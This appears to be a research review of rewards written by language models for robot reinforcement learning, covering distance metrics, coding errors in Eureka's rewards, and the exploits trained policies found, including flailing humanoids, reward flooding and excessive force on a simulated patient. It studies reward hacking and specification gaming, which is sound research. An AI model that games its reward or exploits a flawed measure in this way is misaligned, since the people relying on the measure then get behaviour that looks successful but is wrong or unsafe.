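Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when the sampled transitions came from an expert policy, which never went near that spot. The distance was 0.017 with transitions from random movement. It was 0.397 with a mixture of the two, because the mixture got past the wall and then wandered.

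BIRD's transitions come only from competent policies, so its distances could miss an exploit of this kind. The rewards it compares may agree on those transitions and differ widely elsewhere. The choice of sample mattered less for ordinary learned rewards in the maze, whose distances changed by less than a factor of two across the three samples and whose ranking stayed the same.

Correlation is also unaffected by a constant that a reward adds at every sampled step. For example, a hopping robot might earn a fixed bonus for each step it stays upright, in a task that ends when it falls. The bonus gives the robot a strong reason not to fall, but if the sample contains no falls, every step includes the same bonus, so it would change neither raw correlation nor EPIC.

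Canonicalisation has its own weakness because it pairs states at random, including states that no single step could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward learned from data was never trained on such a step, so its value there is arbitrary. Reward code always returns a number, but the number may not be sensible. Code that calculates speed from two successive positions would calculate an enormous speed for the teleport.

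Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to sample plausible next states. It still removes shaping, and nearly all the transitions it scores are possible or close to possible. But it needs such a model, and its distances apply to that environment. EPIC includes impossible transitions partly because they might be possible in another environment.

EPIC also becomes unstable when the rewards for many transitions are missing. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of those transitions. In a simulation with eight states, they gave every transition the same underlying reward and added random shaping. Canonicalisation should have returned the same value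 every time, and it did when all the transitions were available. The standard deviation of the values was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. DARD varied less, as did the researchers' own measure, SRRD, which adds further correction terms.

This problem is most serious when someone has only a log of past rewards. Machine-designed rewards are code that can score any pair of states, so BIRD's canonicalisation needn't have missing values, though it has some sampling noise because it used 128 samples.

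STARC is a family of measures that also ignores differences between rewards that average out over random outcomes. For example, suppose one reward function gives 1 for tossing a fair coin, and another gives 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Both average 1 per toss, so they rank policies identically. STARC gives them a distance of 0, but EPIC may not. Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and that it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. EPIC gives neither bound when regret is measured relative to the range of possible total rewards.

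They tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version closest to those two. In a continuous robot-arm task, however, sampling noise inflated the STARC estimates. The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.90, when the true distance was 0, compared with 1.38 for a random reward. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but the distances would have been misleading. STARC also requires estimates of a policy's future reward, which Nyanhongo and colleagues consider impractical for large environments.

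### Why the two studies differ

The choice of search method can't be the main reason, because the BIRD paper also ran Eureka's loop and got distances of about 0.2 on Meta-World. The studies differ in several other ways.

| | Ma and colleagues | *Bird's-Eye View* | Evidence on whether it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Whole training runs under the machine's reward | Competent policies | Tested for EPIC in a maze, but not on these rewards |
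| Shaping | Left in | Removed | Neither study compares both measures on the same rewards |
| Tasks | Nine from Isaac Gym | Ten from Meta-World, four from MuJoCo | Agreement varies with the task within each study |
| Writer | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Claude Opus 5 | Untested |
| Possible memory of the reference reward | Less likely | More likely | Untested |

The choice of transitions could strongly affect how closely two rewards agree. When a competent policy opens a drawer, the gripper approaches the handle, grips it and pulls, so nearly everything a sensible designer might reward increases during the attempt. Two rewards with quite different weights will then look alike. Early in training, the arm may drift towards the handle without gripping it, or knock the drawer without holding on. The terms don't all rise together in those transitions, so differences in their weights become visible.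 Comparing against random rewards doesn't correct for this, because random rewards wouldn't be expected to increase with progress.

Removing the shaping might also explain some of the gap. For example, the human reward for Isaac Gym's Ant includes a progress term that is almost potential-based, so EPIC largely cancels it, while raw correlation counts it in full. If the machine's reward lacks this term or scales it differently, the raw correlation can be low even though much the same policies score well under both rewards.

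The results clearly depend to some extent on the tasks. Eureka's correlations fell on harder tasks, and BIRD's distances were larger on MuJoCo than on Meta-World. But the two studies share no tasks, so neither shows what its measure would give on the other's tasks.

The BIRD researchers say information about these public benchmarks may have leaked into the language model. Ma and colleagues thought this unlikely for GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, around or before the release of Isaac Gym. Meta-World had been public since 2019, so its rewards could have appeared many times in Claude Opus 5's training data. If the model had memorized them, we would expect its first attempts to be closest to them and later ones to be further away, which is roughly what happened on Meta-World. But the same would happen if the model began with a conventional reward and then adapted it to the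 learner. Memorization also doesn't easily explain the larger distances on MuJoCo, whose standard tasks are older and at least as well known.

Researchers could separate the effects of sampling from those of shaping by scoring the same set of rewards with both measures on both kinds of transition, without training a new designer. Testing for memorization would require tasks whose rewards nobody has published.

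Both studies also leave out a more basic comparison, between two people's rewards for the same task. Human rewards can differ a lot, as MotrixLab's and Isaac Gym's do for opening a drawer. If two experts' rewards are typically 0.3 apart, then a machine-written reward that is 0.2 from a human one is well within the human range, and even a distance of 0.45 may be due more to the task than to who or what wrote the reward.

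## Unfamiliar terms in machine-written rewards, read line by line

A correlation of −0.30 shows that two drawer rewards disagree, but finding out which line of code is responsible, and whether that line does any good, requires reading the code. Ma and colleagues print several of Eureka's rewards in full. Three of them, two for turning an object with the Shadow Hand and one for opening the drawer, contain terms that few people would write. Ma and colleagues don't report the values in the tables below, but anyone can check them by working through the printed code with a calculator, which is how they were obtained.

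An odd term may be a discovery that improves the policy. It may be a harmless error that doesn't do what the code comments describe but leaves the policy about as good. Or it may just have been part of a winning reward, and nobody has tested its effect separately. Fitness alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because the outer loop scores each reward as a whole.

### Style that comes from the prompt

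Eureka's rewards contain many exponentials and many constants called temperatures, which set how quickly a term changes. Both come from the prompt, which suggests exponentials and requires every transformed term to have its own named temperature. People use exponentials too, as in the human reward for CatchUnderarm.

One of the Shadow Hand rewards contains a leftover from this instruction. The code sets a variable called `rotation_temp` to 20 but never uses it, and the formula on the line above already has the number 20 typed in. GPT-4 copied the unused variable into the next version.

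### A sign error in measuring rotation

The Shadow Hand reward that correlated at −0.26 with the human one has a stranger fault. The task is to turn an object to a target orientation. The simulator stores each orientation as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to 1. Every orientation has two equally correct quaternions, q and −q.

The reward multiplies the object's four numbers by the target's and adds up the results to get d. If the object is an angle θ away from its target, d is either cos(θ/2) or −cos(θ/2), depending on which of the two quaternions the simulator happens to hold. So d = 1 and d = −1 both mean perfect alignment, and d = 0 means that the object is 180 degrees off. The code then computes

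rotation term = exp(−0.5 × min(d, 1 − d))

Because d can be negative, taking the minimum does not keep the distance between 0 and 1, contrary to a comment in the code. The last column shows what the term would be if the code used 1 − |d| as the distance.

| d | How far off the object is | Rotation term | Term with the sign ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.87 | 60° | 0.94 | 0.94 |
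| 0.5 | 120° | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| −0.87 | 60° | 1.54 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 0° | 1.65 | 1.00 |

An object facing exactly the wrong way can get the same reward as a perfectly aligned one, and perfect alignment gives a reward of either 1 or 1.65 depending on the quaternion's arbitrary sign. The human-written CatchUnderarm reward avoids this problem with an angle formula that gives the same answer for either sign.

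Yet the policy trained on the faulty reward scored 1.45, compared with 1 for the human reward. The term's values in the table may explain why. The term has only two peaks, d = 1 and d = −1, and both are correct orientations. If the object starts 180 degrees off, the term rises the whole way as it turns towards d = −1, but dips to 0.78 before climbing back to 1 if it turns towards d = 1. A learner that keeps increasing this term will therefore reach the target from almost any starting orientation, though it may take the longer way round.

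That makes the error look close to harmless. It might even help, since the term rises steadily over 240 degrees of turning and so gives the learner some guidance when the object is far off. The other Shadow Hand reward has a much narrower peak:

rotation term = exp(−20 × |d − 1| / 2)

This is 1 at d = 1, about 0.05 when the object is 90 degrees off, and nearly zero both at 180 degrees and at d = −1, where the object is perfectly aligned. The two rewards are therefore wrong in opposite ways about the same minus sign, but PPO learned to turn the object under both.

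### Full marks for distant fingertips

The reward with the faulty minimum also scores the five fingertips. A fingertip x metres from the object's centre gets exp(−10x), which falls from 1 at the centre to 0.37 at 10 centimetres. Beyond 10 centimetres, the code multiplies the distance by zero before taking the exponential, so the fingertip gets 1, the highest possible score. The code averages the five scores, multiplies the average by the rotation term, and subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is beyond 10 centimetres.

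| Position of the fingertips | Average score | Total when d = 1 | Total when d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 5 cm | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| All five at 9 cm | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Four at 5 cm, one beyond 10 cm | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| All five beyond 10 cm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.15 |

The reward falls a lot when the first fingertip moves away, but rises somewhat with each later one. If the object is aligned at d = −1, the reward is higher for an open hand than for one with all its fingertips at 5 centimetres.

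In practice, the penalty of 0.5 probably hides most of this fault. A hand that starts with its fingers around the object loses reward as soon as it lifts one, and a hand that has let go can't turn the object to the next target. One mistake seems to partly offset another. Ma and colleagues offer the reward as an example of a counterintuitive design principle, but the comment about the range of 0 to 1 suggests a slip, though a slip could still be useful.

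### A drawer term that grows from 1 to 2,440

The drawer reward is short. If g is the distance from the gripper to the handle, l and r are the distances from the left and right fingers to the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open, all in metres, the reward is

1 / (1 + 20g) + exp(−20(l + r)) + exp(20x)

The first two terms can't exceed 1. The third has no such limit.

| Drawer open by | Opening term | Added by the next centimetre |
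|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 m | 2.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 m | 7.39 | 1.64 |
| 0.2 m | 54.6 | 12.1 |
| 0.3 m | 403 | 89 |
| 0.39 m | 2,441 | 540 |

The terms are well balanced at the start, when moving the gripper from 5 centimetres away to 2 centimetres away adds 0.21, about as much as opening the drawer by its first centimetre. Once the drawer is open by 10 centimetres, one more centimetre adds nearly as much as the combined maximum of the two gripper terms. Reaching and gripping therefore matter mainly at the start, which is sensible for opening a drawer.

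GPT-4 probably didn't plan this. The prompt recommends exponentials for keeping a term within a fixed range, and exp(20x) does the opposite. All three constants are 20, which also suggests that GPT-4 didn't choose each one for its effect. MotrixLab's drawer reward also has an exponential opening term, but its 20 is outside the exponential, so the term reaches only about 9.5 at 0.39 metres.

The most likely cause of the negative correlation is still that the human reward returns −1 when a finger is too far past the handle, while the machine-designed reward has no such rule. If the arm did hook the drawer open from behind the handle, the machine-designed reward differs mainly by leaving out a rule about how the arm should open the drawer. Someone could confirm this from recordings of the training run by counting how often the human code returned −1 while the drawer was wide open.

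The reward's normalised score of 11.98 is Eureka's gain in success rate over the fitness reward, divided by the difference between the human reward and the fitness reward, so it doesn't mean that the policy opened twelve times as many drawers. Success rates can't exceed 1, so Eureka's gain can't either, and the human reward's difference can be at most 1 / 11.98, or about 0.08. The human reward therefore barely changed the success rate in this set-up. Another reward could beat it by a wide margin without containing any new idea, especially if something in the human reward was hindering learning.

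### A speed penalty that vanishes at high speed

The third case comes from the log of a Shadow Hand search. The first version of the reward contained only the narrow rotation term. GPT-4 then added a term described as a penalty for large angular velocities, meant to make the spinning more stable. When the object's turning speed v is above 5 radians per second, the code subtracts exp(−10(v − 5)). Otherwise it subtracts nothing.

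| Turning speed | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | 0 |
| Just above 5 | 1.00 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 |
| 5.3 | 0.05 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.00005 |

The penalty is largest when the object spins just above the limit and almost zero when it spins much faster. GPT-4 seems to have left out "1 −" at the front of the term. With it, the penalty would start at zero and rise towards 1. GPT-4 used that form correctly in the Kettle reward.

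The faulty version could still work as a speed limit for a policy that starts out slow, because speeding up means passing through the range of speeds that is heavily penalized. It would have little effect on a policy that already turns the object at 6 radians per second, and none if the object's speed never gets near 5.

The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after the penalty was added, but luck could explain the rise, because each version had only one training run and the second was the best of a batch of 16. If the new term did nothing, so that each of the 16 rewards had a true average of 9.29, and runs varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.65, the best of the 16 would be expected to score about 10.4.

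Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that whether one training run per reward is enough depends on the task. In a grid world where an agent needs a key to open a door, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between rewards written by a language model but only 0.3 points between training runs, so one run per reward is plenty. In their tests with simulated bodies, the estimated variation from chance in training and other unexplained sources was larger than the variation between rewards. They didn't test the Shadow Hand, but it has more in common with those bodies than with a grid.

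In the training summary that prompted the change, the rotation term's average stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 for almost the whole run, even though the number of successes in a row rose from 0.83 to 8.83. According to Eureka's standard advice, a flat term is a sign that PPO can't optimise it. Here the term was probably flat because every success brings a new random target, so the object's average alignment hardly changed even as the hand got better at reaching targets.

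Another version of this reward in the Eureka paper still has the backwards penalty, now with a limit of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2. In the same example, the search corrected a different sign error. An earlier line added the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, which rewarded the hand for staying away, and the revision replaced it with a term that rewards closeness. Selection may explain why only this error was fixed, because rewarding distance would hurt fitness quickly, while a penalty that rarely applies would not.

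### Names that don't match what a term does

Changing only a term's constants can also change what it does. For example, GPT-4 divided the torso height by 10 in the running humanoid's posture term. At the height implied by the log, about 1.2 metres, the new term is 1.13. If the torso sinks by 30 centimetres, the term drops only to 1.09.

The code still labels this term a posture reward, but it now adds almost the same amount at every step. In the logged run, episodes grew from about 32 steps to 136, so many evidently ended early, presumably because the humanoid fell. A near-constant reward per step acts as a bonus for staying up, so the term seems to mostly encourage survival rather than an upright torso. Part of that bonus offsets the new energy penalty, which subtracts at least 1 at every step.

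### Tests that would separate discoveries from passengers

The standard test is an ablation, which means changing or removing one part of the reward, retraining, and comparing the results. The Eureka paper reports no ablations of individual terms in these rewards. Each comparison below would need several training runs per version.

| Part of the reward | Version to compare it with | Result that would point to a discovery |
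|---|---|---|
| Rotation term with d | The same term with 1 − \|d\| as the distance | The corrected term does worse |
| Fingertip score and its penalty | exp(−10x) at every distance, with no penalty | The plain score does worse |
| exp(20x) for the drawer | 1 + 20x, which starts at the same value and slope | The straight line does worse |
| No rule about finger position | The human reward without its −1 line | The human reward still does badly |
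| Backwards speed penalty | No penalty, then the corrected penalty | Both alternatives do worse |

Removing one term at a time could give the wrong answer for the fingertips. Without the penalty of 0.5, the hand would earn more by opening, so performance would probably collapse. The penalty would then look like an important idea, though it matters only because of the mistake beside it. The comparison therefore has to replace the penalty and the mistake together.

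Whether a reward term helps can also depend on the fitness measure. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) tests a five-term reward for training a language model to use software tools by removing each term in turn and retraining. Without the term for choosing good arguments, the model scored 4.2 points lower on one benchmark, but its score on another rose because it made tool calls more aggressively.

Some checks need no training. For the speed penalty, it would be enough to count how often the object turns at between 5 and 5.5 radians per second. If it almost never does, the term has little effect.

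It may also help to tell the language model what to look for. Wang and colleagues read rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and found two common faults. One was reward flooding, where the agent accumulates shaping reward without finishing the task. The other was misunderstanding what a variable means, and the quaternion error would fit that description. On the key-and-door task, their system, which diagnoses and rewrites rewards, raised success from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. Giving the model a fixed list of common faults, without diagnosing the particular reward, achieved much of the same gain.

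### An evolved reward that reduces to almost nothing

Mistakes like these could be specific to language models, which write comments and variable names that a reader can compare with the code. Evolved programs have neither, so a reader can only interpret the arithmetic. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues, 2020) describes LISR, a system that evolves rewards as small trees of operations such as adding, taking a cosine or choosing the larger of two numbers. LISR limits the trees to three layers so that people can analyse them.

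Sheikh and colleagues print one example of a machine-written reward function, from PixelCopter, a game in which a helicopter has to avoid the floor, the ceiling and a series of blocks. The function has 22 operations and uses the helicopter's position, its distances from obstacles and a number, a, representing its latest action. They write that the reward appears to rely on trigonometric functions of position, but that they can't claim it is interpretable.

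Working backwards from the last line shows that none of those positions matter:

1. The reward is the smaller of a/10 and z, where z is 1 if two intermediate results are exactly equal and 0 if they aren't.
2. One of those results is minus an absolute value, so it is never above 0.
3. The other is either a² or a number that is at least 0.1, so it is never below 0.
4. The two can therefore be equal only if both are 0, which requires a to be 0. The reward is then the smaller of 0 and 1, which is 0.
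5. In every other case z is 0, and the reward is the smaller of a/10 and 0.

The whole program therefore returns a/10 when a is negative and 0 otherwise. If the game numbers its actions from 0 upwards, as is usual, the reward is always 0.

A policy can't learn anything about flying from such a reward, yet Sheikh and colleagues report that learners using only evolved rewards reached the maximum score in PixelCopter. LISR trains many learners at once, each with its own tree, and keeps changing the trees during training, so a good policy could have learned from an earlier tree and kept its skill after a mutation made the tree useless. The printed tree might also belong to one of the weaker learners, since the paper doesn't identify whose it is.

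On three of four simulated bodies, LISR clearly outperformed a version that only evolved policies and had no learned rewards. Sheikh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the evolved rewards, but LISR also adds a second kind of learner to the population. A fairer control would keep those learners and give them random reward trees, or no reward at all.

Bai and colleagues describe genetic programming as a way to produce interpretable solutions. This example supports the weaker claim that someone can work out what the program does because it is short, even though the code is misleading at first glance. The neural network that Sheikh and colleagues used for comparison computes its reward with 5,634 parameters, too many for anyone to simplify by hand.

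### Speed multiplied by posture

Odd terms can be harmful. In Wang and colleagues' simplest task, crossing a small grid with lava in it, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without reward shaping and 38.2% of the time with a reward that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote on its first attempt. The results varied a lot between runs, but the extra terms didn't seem to help.

In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked several systems to turn a written task into a complete training program, including the reward. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code for Ant, a four-legged walking robot, that ran without errors in nine of ten trials, but none of the trained policies met the standard for success. The results for the humanoid were the same.

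One of the Ant rewards begins with

2 × forward speed × heading × uprightness

Heading is a score for facing the right way, and uprightness is a score for keeping the body level. The reward adds at most 0.8 for uprightness, 0.5 for heading and 0.4 for height. It subtracts penalties, with weights of up to 5, for moving sideways, moving up and down, jumping, being too low and ending the episode early.

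Because the terms are multiplied, the ant gets full credit for speed only when its posture is good. Suppose all three scores run from 0 to 1. An ant that stands still in perfect posture gets 1.7 per step. One that stumbles forward at half a metre per second, with heading and uprightness at 0.5 and height at 1, gets 0.25 for speed and 1.05 for the rest, or 1.3 before any penalties, so it would do better to stand still. If the reward simply added 2 × speed, the stumbling ant would get 2.05, more than it would get by standing still.

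The humanoid's reward has the same structure, with penalties of up to 8. Je-Gal and colleagues think these gates and penalties weaken the signal that an untrained policy needs to discover walking. Their own system kept forward speed as a separate term, and 40% of its humanoid trials succeeded. But they based their diagnosis on reading the failed code. They didn't test it by removing the gates and retraining, and their system also differed in other ways.

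Rewards not written by language models can also gate speed. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) describes a reward for a simulated human body that multiplies a score for forward speed by scores for not drifting sideways and not turning the head too fast. Gating can also work well, as in RDA's package-pushing reward, which got the humanoid to push properly by multiplying forward movement by hand contact.

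The rewards a gate blocks, and those the agent can still earn while it is closed, seem to matter more. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses gates to train a spacecraft to catch a tumbling object. Rewards for steadying the object become available only after well-centred contact, so the spacecraft can't collect them by nudging the object with the tip of an arm. For the robot arms, the values of two gates always add up to 1. As one gate closes the other opens, so the total reward available stays about the same while the behaviour that earns it changes.

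*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends putting rewards for good behaviour behind a gate that opens when the answer is correct. In the project it describes, this stopped the model from collecting those rewards while its answers got worse. It also warns that if almost every answer fails, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing. Claude's Ant reward does the reverse, putting the main goal of moving forward behind the secondary goal of good posture.

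The human-written drawer reward uses a less strict version of the same idea. It gives credit q for opening the drawer and adds a weighted q if the fingers are around the handle, so opening the drawer without that grip still earns some reward. Claude could have written the Ant's speed term this way, as speed + speed × heading × uprightness.

Claude Code also had no outer loop in these trials. It could revise its program up to five times in response to error messages, but nobody trained policies with a batch of its rewards and kept the best one. Eureka's loop would have discarded a reward that left the ant standing still as soon as another candidate got it to walk. The backwards speed penalty and the distant fingertips passed that kind of selection, which was never applied to the gated walking rewards.

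## Exploits found after training

Whether reward code looks tidy or odd doesn't reliably predict how the trained policy will behave, so finding exploits requires watching trained policies. When a policy behaves strangely, the cause may be the machine-designed reward or the human-written fitness measure used to evaluate the policy. Selection removes exploits that lower fitness, keeps those that raise it and misses those that never come up, so an exploit that survives a long search often points to a flaw in the fitness measure.

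### A humanoid that moved by squat jumps

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues taught Isaac Gym's humanoid to run without a fitness function. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and PPO trained a policy with it. A person then watched the result and typed a comment, which replaced the usual training summary.

| Round | Main terms GPT-4 wrote or changed | What the humanoid did | What the person asked for |
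|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward speed, minus penalties for energy use, joints at their limits and falling | Squat-jumped forward | Forward running |
| 2 | Added credit for "alternating legs" and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping | Waddled like a duck, with its torso very low | Upright running |
| 3 | Doubled the torso credit, added credit for height, and gave −1 if the torso was below 1 metre | Hopped on one foot | Upright running |
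| 4 | Added penalties for uneven leg use and fast rotation, but dropped both height terms | No description | The low-torso penalty back |
| 5 | Restored the low-torso penalty | Ran with a steadier gait | |

GPT-4's first reward was based only on forward speed, and it counted the humanoid as fallen only if its torso tilted more than about 41 degrees. These rules allow a squat jump. Eureka's usual fitness measure for this task is also forward speed alone, so an ordinary search would have had no basis for rejecting a fast squat jump. The task description says "run", but neither GPT-4's reward nor the human-written measure checks whether the humanoid is running.

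The duck walk exploited a gap in the machine-designed reward, which did not depend on height until the third round. The term for an upright torso measured the torso's tilt, not its height, so a humanoid squatting with a straight back got full credit.

Some of GPT-4's other corrections couldn't have worked as intended. The jumping penalty is supposed to check whether the feet are off the ground, but it reads the forces in two joints instead of the foot sensors, which come later in the observation. The code also adds up the penalty over all the simulated humanoids and subtracts the same total from each, so a humanoid that jumps loses no more reward than one that doesn't.

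The term meant to encourage alternating legs rewards the difference between the first two entries in the list of joint positions. Even if these joints are in the legs, holding them apart yields at least as much reward as swinging them back and forth. They may not be in the legs, since the first two joints of MuJoCo's humanoid are in its waist.

The person nevertheless got a better gait within five rounds. The terms for height and tilt do use the correct values, so they may account for most of the improvement. Luck may also have helped, because each reward got only one training run. Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that giving feedback wouldn't require expertise, but the fourth comment pointed out that a term was missing from the code, which someone who only watched the humanoid wouldn't have known.

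Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the best policy from the original Eureka search. The students hadn't worked on the project, and their familiarity with reinforcement learning varied widely. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

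The preferred policy was slower, so a search that selected by speed would have ranked it below the other one. The study is therefore fairly good evidence of a flaw in the fitness measure. It is weaker evidence about human feedback in general, because all 20 students judged the same two policies. The original policy in the video may not have been a squat jumper, since the squat jump came from the first reward in the feedback experiment.

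### High scores for flailing

The human study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers many more policies. Two of its authors rated 257 clips from 22 tasks. Each clip showed one episode of a policy trained under a machine-designed reward. They used five-point scales to rate completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The interface hid which method had produced each clip.

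The clearest failures came from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The high-scoring humanoids flailed. Across all HumanoidBench clips, the raters gave the lowest possible score in 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings, and they were highly confident in every one.

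A learned policy might flail because the machine-designed reward encourages flailing or because of a quirk of the learning algorithm. To test whether the human-written reference reward was at fault, the BIRD researchers used two scripted policies, which follow fixed instructions. One hops while facing backwards, and the other rocks in place. Both scored about as high on the reference reward as the learned policies. Neither a machine-designed reward nor a learning algorithm had shaped their behaviour, so the fault must lie in the reference reward.

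The reference reward's main components may explain how this can happen. For walking, it multiplies scores for standing upright, moving at close to 1 metre per second and using little control effort. For crawling, the posture scores are instead for keeping low and staying inside a tunnel. None of these components measures which way the robot faces or how its legs move, so hopping backwards can score well. Why rocking in place scores well is less clear, though brief forward lurches might earn some of the speed score.

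The scripts don't show that the rewards Claude Opus 5 wrote were good. Those rewards trained the flailing policies, and a better reward might have produced a normal walk. But most of the methods tested on HumanoidBench ranked candidates by the reference reward, so a natural walk would have had no advantage over flailing that scored equally well.

The most worrying case came from Assistax, a set of tasks in which a robot arm helps a simulated patient. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms and, according to the BIRD paper, enough to cause severe pain.

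This reference reward does include terms for contact force, but they evidently penalized the policy too little. Adding up rewards over a long episode can hide a brief disaster. For example, if an ordinary step earns 1 point and a dangerous one loses 50, a single dangerous step in an episode of 1,000 lowers the total by only about 5%. Assistax also has a separate reward meant to reflect human preferences. The itch-scratching policy scored poorly on it, but the search methods didn't use it for selection.

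The BIRD researchers improved RDA's search with a few simple design choices, creating two new methods. ERA-S selects rewards using the benchmark's reference reward or success check, and ERA-U selects them using a model that takes images of the robot as input. They ranked first and second overall on the 21 benchmark tasks, but neither was consistently both successful and natural on Assistax or HumanoidBench. The researchers hypothesize that the gap between scores and natural behaviour will widen as reward-design methods become stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

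### When people and benchmarks disagree

The table compares the raters' judgments with the benchmark's score for the same episode. Both averages are on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlations are rank correlations, with 95% intervals for completion.

| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Correlation with completion | Correlation with naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
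| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | Not rated |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | Too little variation |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.76) | 0.47 |

The benchmarks' and raters' overall averages are almost equal, but only because opposite disagreements cancel out. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark's scores were higher than the raters' because it rewards upright forward movement that they didn't regard as walking. On Assistax, the raters gave the higher scores. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target. The benchmark's score depends on contact and force, so it is probably the better measure of completion there.

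A weak correlation therefore doesn't show which side is wrong. The correlation for HumanoidBench is also low partly because the raters thought few clips were any good, so their ratings varied little.

Exploits were much less common outside HumanoidBench. Across the study, raters gave high completion scores to 75 clips, and 11 of those (15%) had low naturalness. The researchers chose clips to cover a wide range of benchmark scores, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often machine-designed rewards go wrong. It also leaves out most of the flailing humanoids, which raters didn't think had completed the task.

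Both raters had co-written the paper, so they knew the study's purpose and were more familiar with the tasks than most people would be. They agreed fairly well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, at 0.54. Those figures come from only 24 and 17 clips that both rated. Naturalness is also harder to judge for a robot arm than for a humanoid, since there is no familiar way for an arm to move. The raters were highly confident in 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax.

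These limits matter most for the correlations. They matter less for the humanoids, because other people would probably agree that flailing isn't walking. The simulator measured the 3-kilonewton force, so that figure doesn't depend on the raters.

The BIRD researchers also had Claude Opus 5 rate completion. For policies with high benchmark scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. They conclude that the model is least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones. This is worrying for methods that use such a model as their selector, but some of the disagreement could reflect sound judgment, since a judge that refused to reward flailing would also differ from the benchmark.

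People caught some problems that the automatic judge had missed. The judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers re-rendered after viewing them. The researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions. Either fault could steer a search towards the wrong behaviour, even if the machine wrote a perfect reward for the instructions it received.

### A catalogue of faulty rewards

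HumanoidBench's exploits persist because they pass selection. Wang and colleagues studied rewards with little or no selection, where the machine's own mistakes are easier to see. In their small grid worlds, Claude Haiku 4.5 adds shaping to a reward for finishing the task, and PPO trains the agent. They found reward flooding, misunderstandings of the environment, and a third, rarer kind of fault.

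Reward flooding was one of the most damaging exploits. In the key-and-door task, one reward function gave 0.02 points for every step forward. Fifty steps therefore added up to 1 point, the most this kind of grid world gives for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The success measure clearly shows that this policy is bad, so the fault is in the machine-designed reward.

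Another reward for the same task gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but also 0.01 for every step it held the key before opening the door. An agent that waited 25 steps would get as much reward for waiting as for opening the door. In a short trial, agents trained under this reward succeeded 29% of the time. Claude removed the reward for waiting, and two revisions later, agents given full training under its final reward succeeded 99% of the time. That final version gave slightly more for opening the door and penalised the agent for staying put too long.

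The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment. Claude sometimes treated the action numbers as compass directions, though 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "go forward". It also sometimes used variables that weren't in the documentation. Less often, the reward shaping was too weak to guide the agent, which is hard to distinguish from a failure of training.

People were partly responsible for the misunderstandings, because the original prompt described the environment only briefly. When Wang and colleagues fully described the actions and variables, every accepted reward passed their checks for invalid actions and undocumented variables. Those checks can't catch every error of meaning, but the result suggests that better instructions prevent many of these mistakes.

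Researchers also tested what a revision needs in order to help. The table gives success rates over ten runs. In the key corridor, the agent has to find a key and get through a locked door.

| What Claude received | Key and door | Key corridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Training scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
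| Scores, the list and a diagnosis of the current reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

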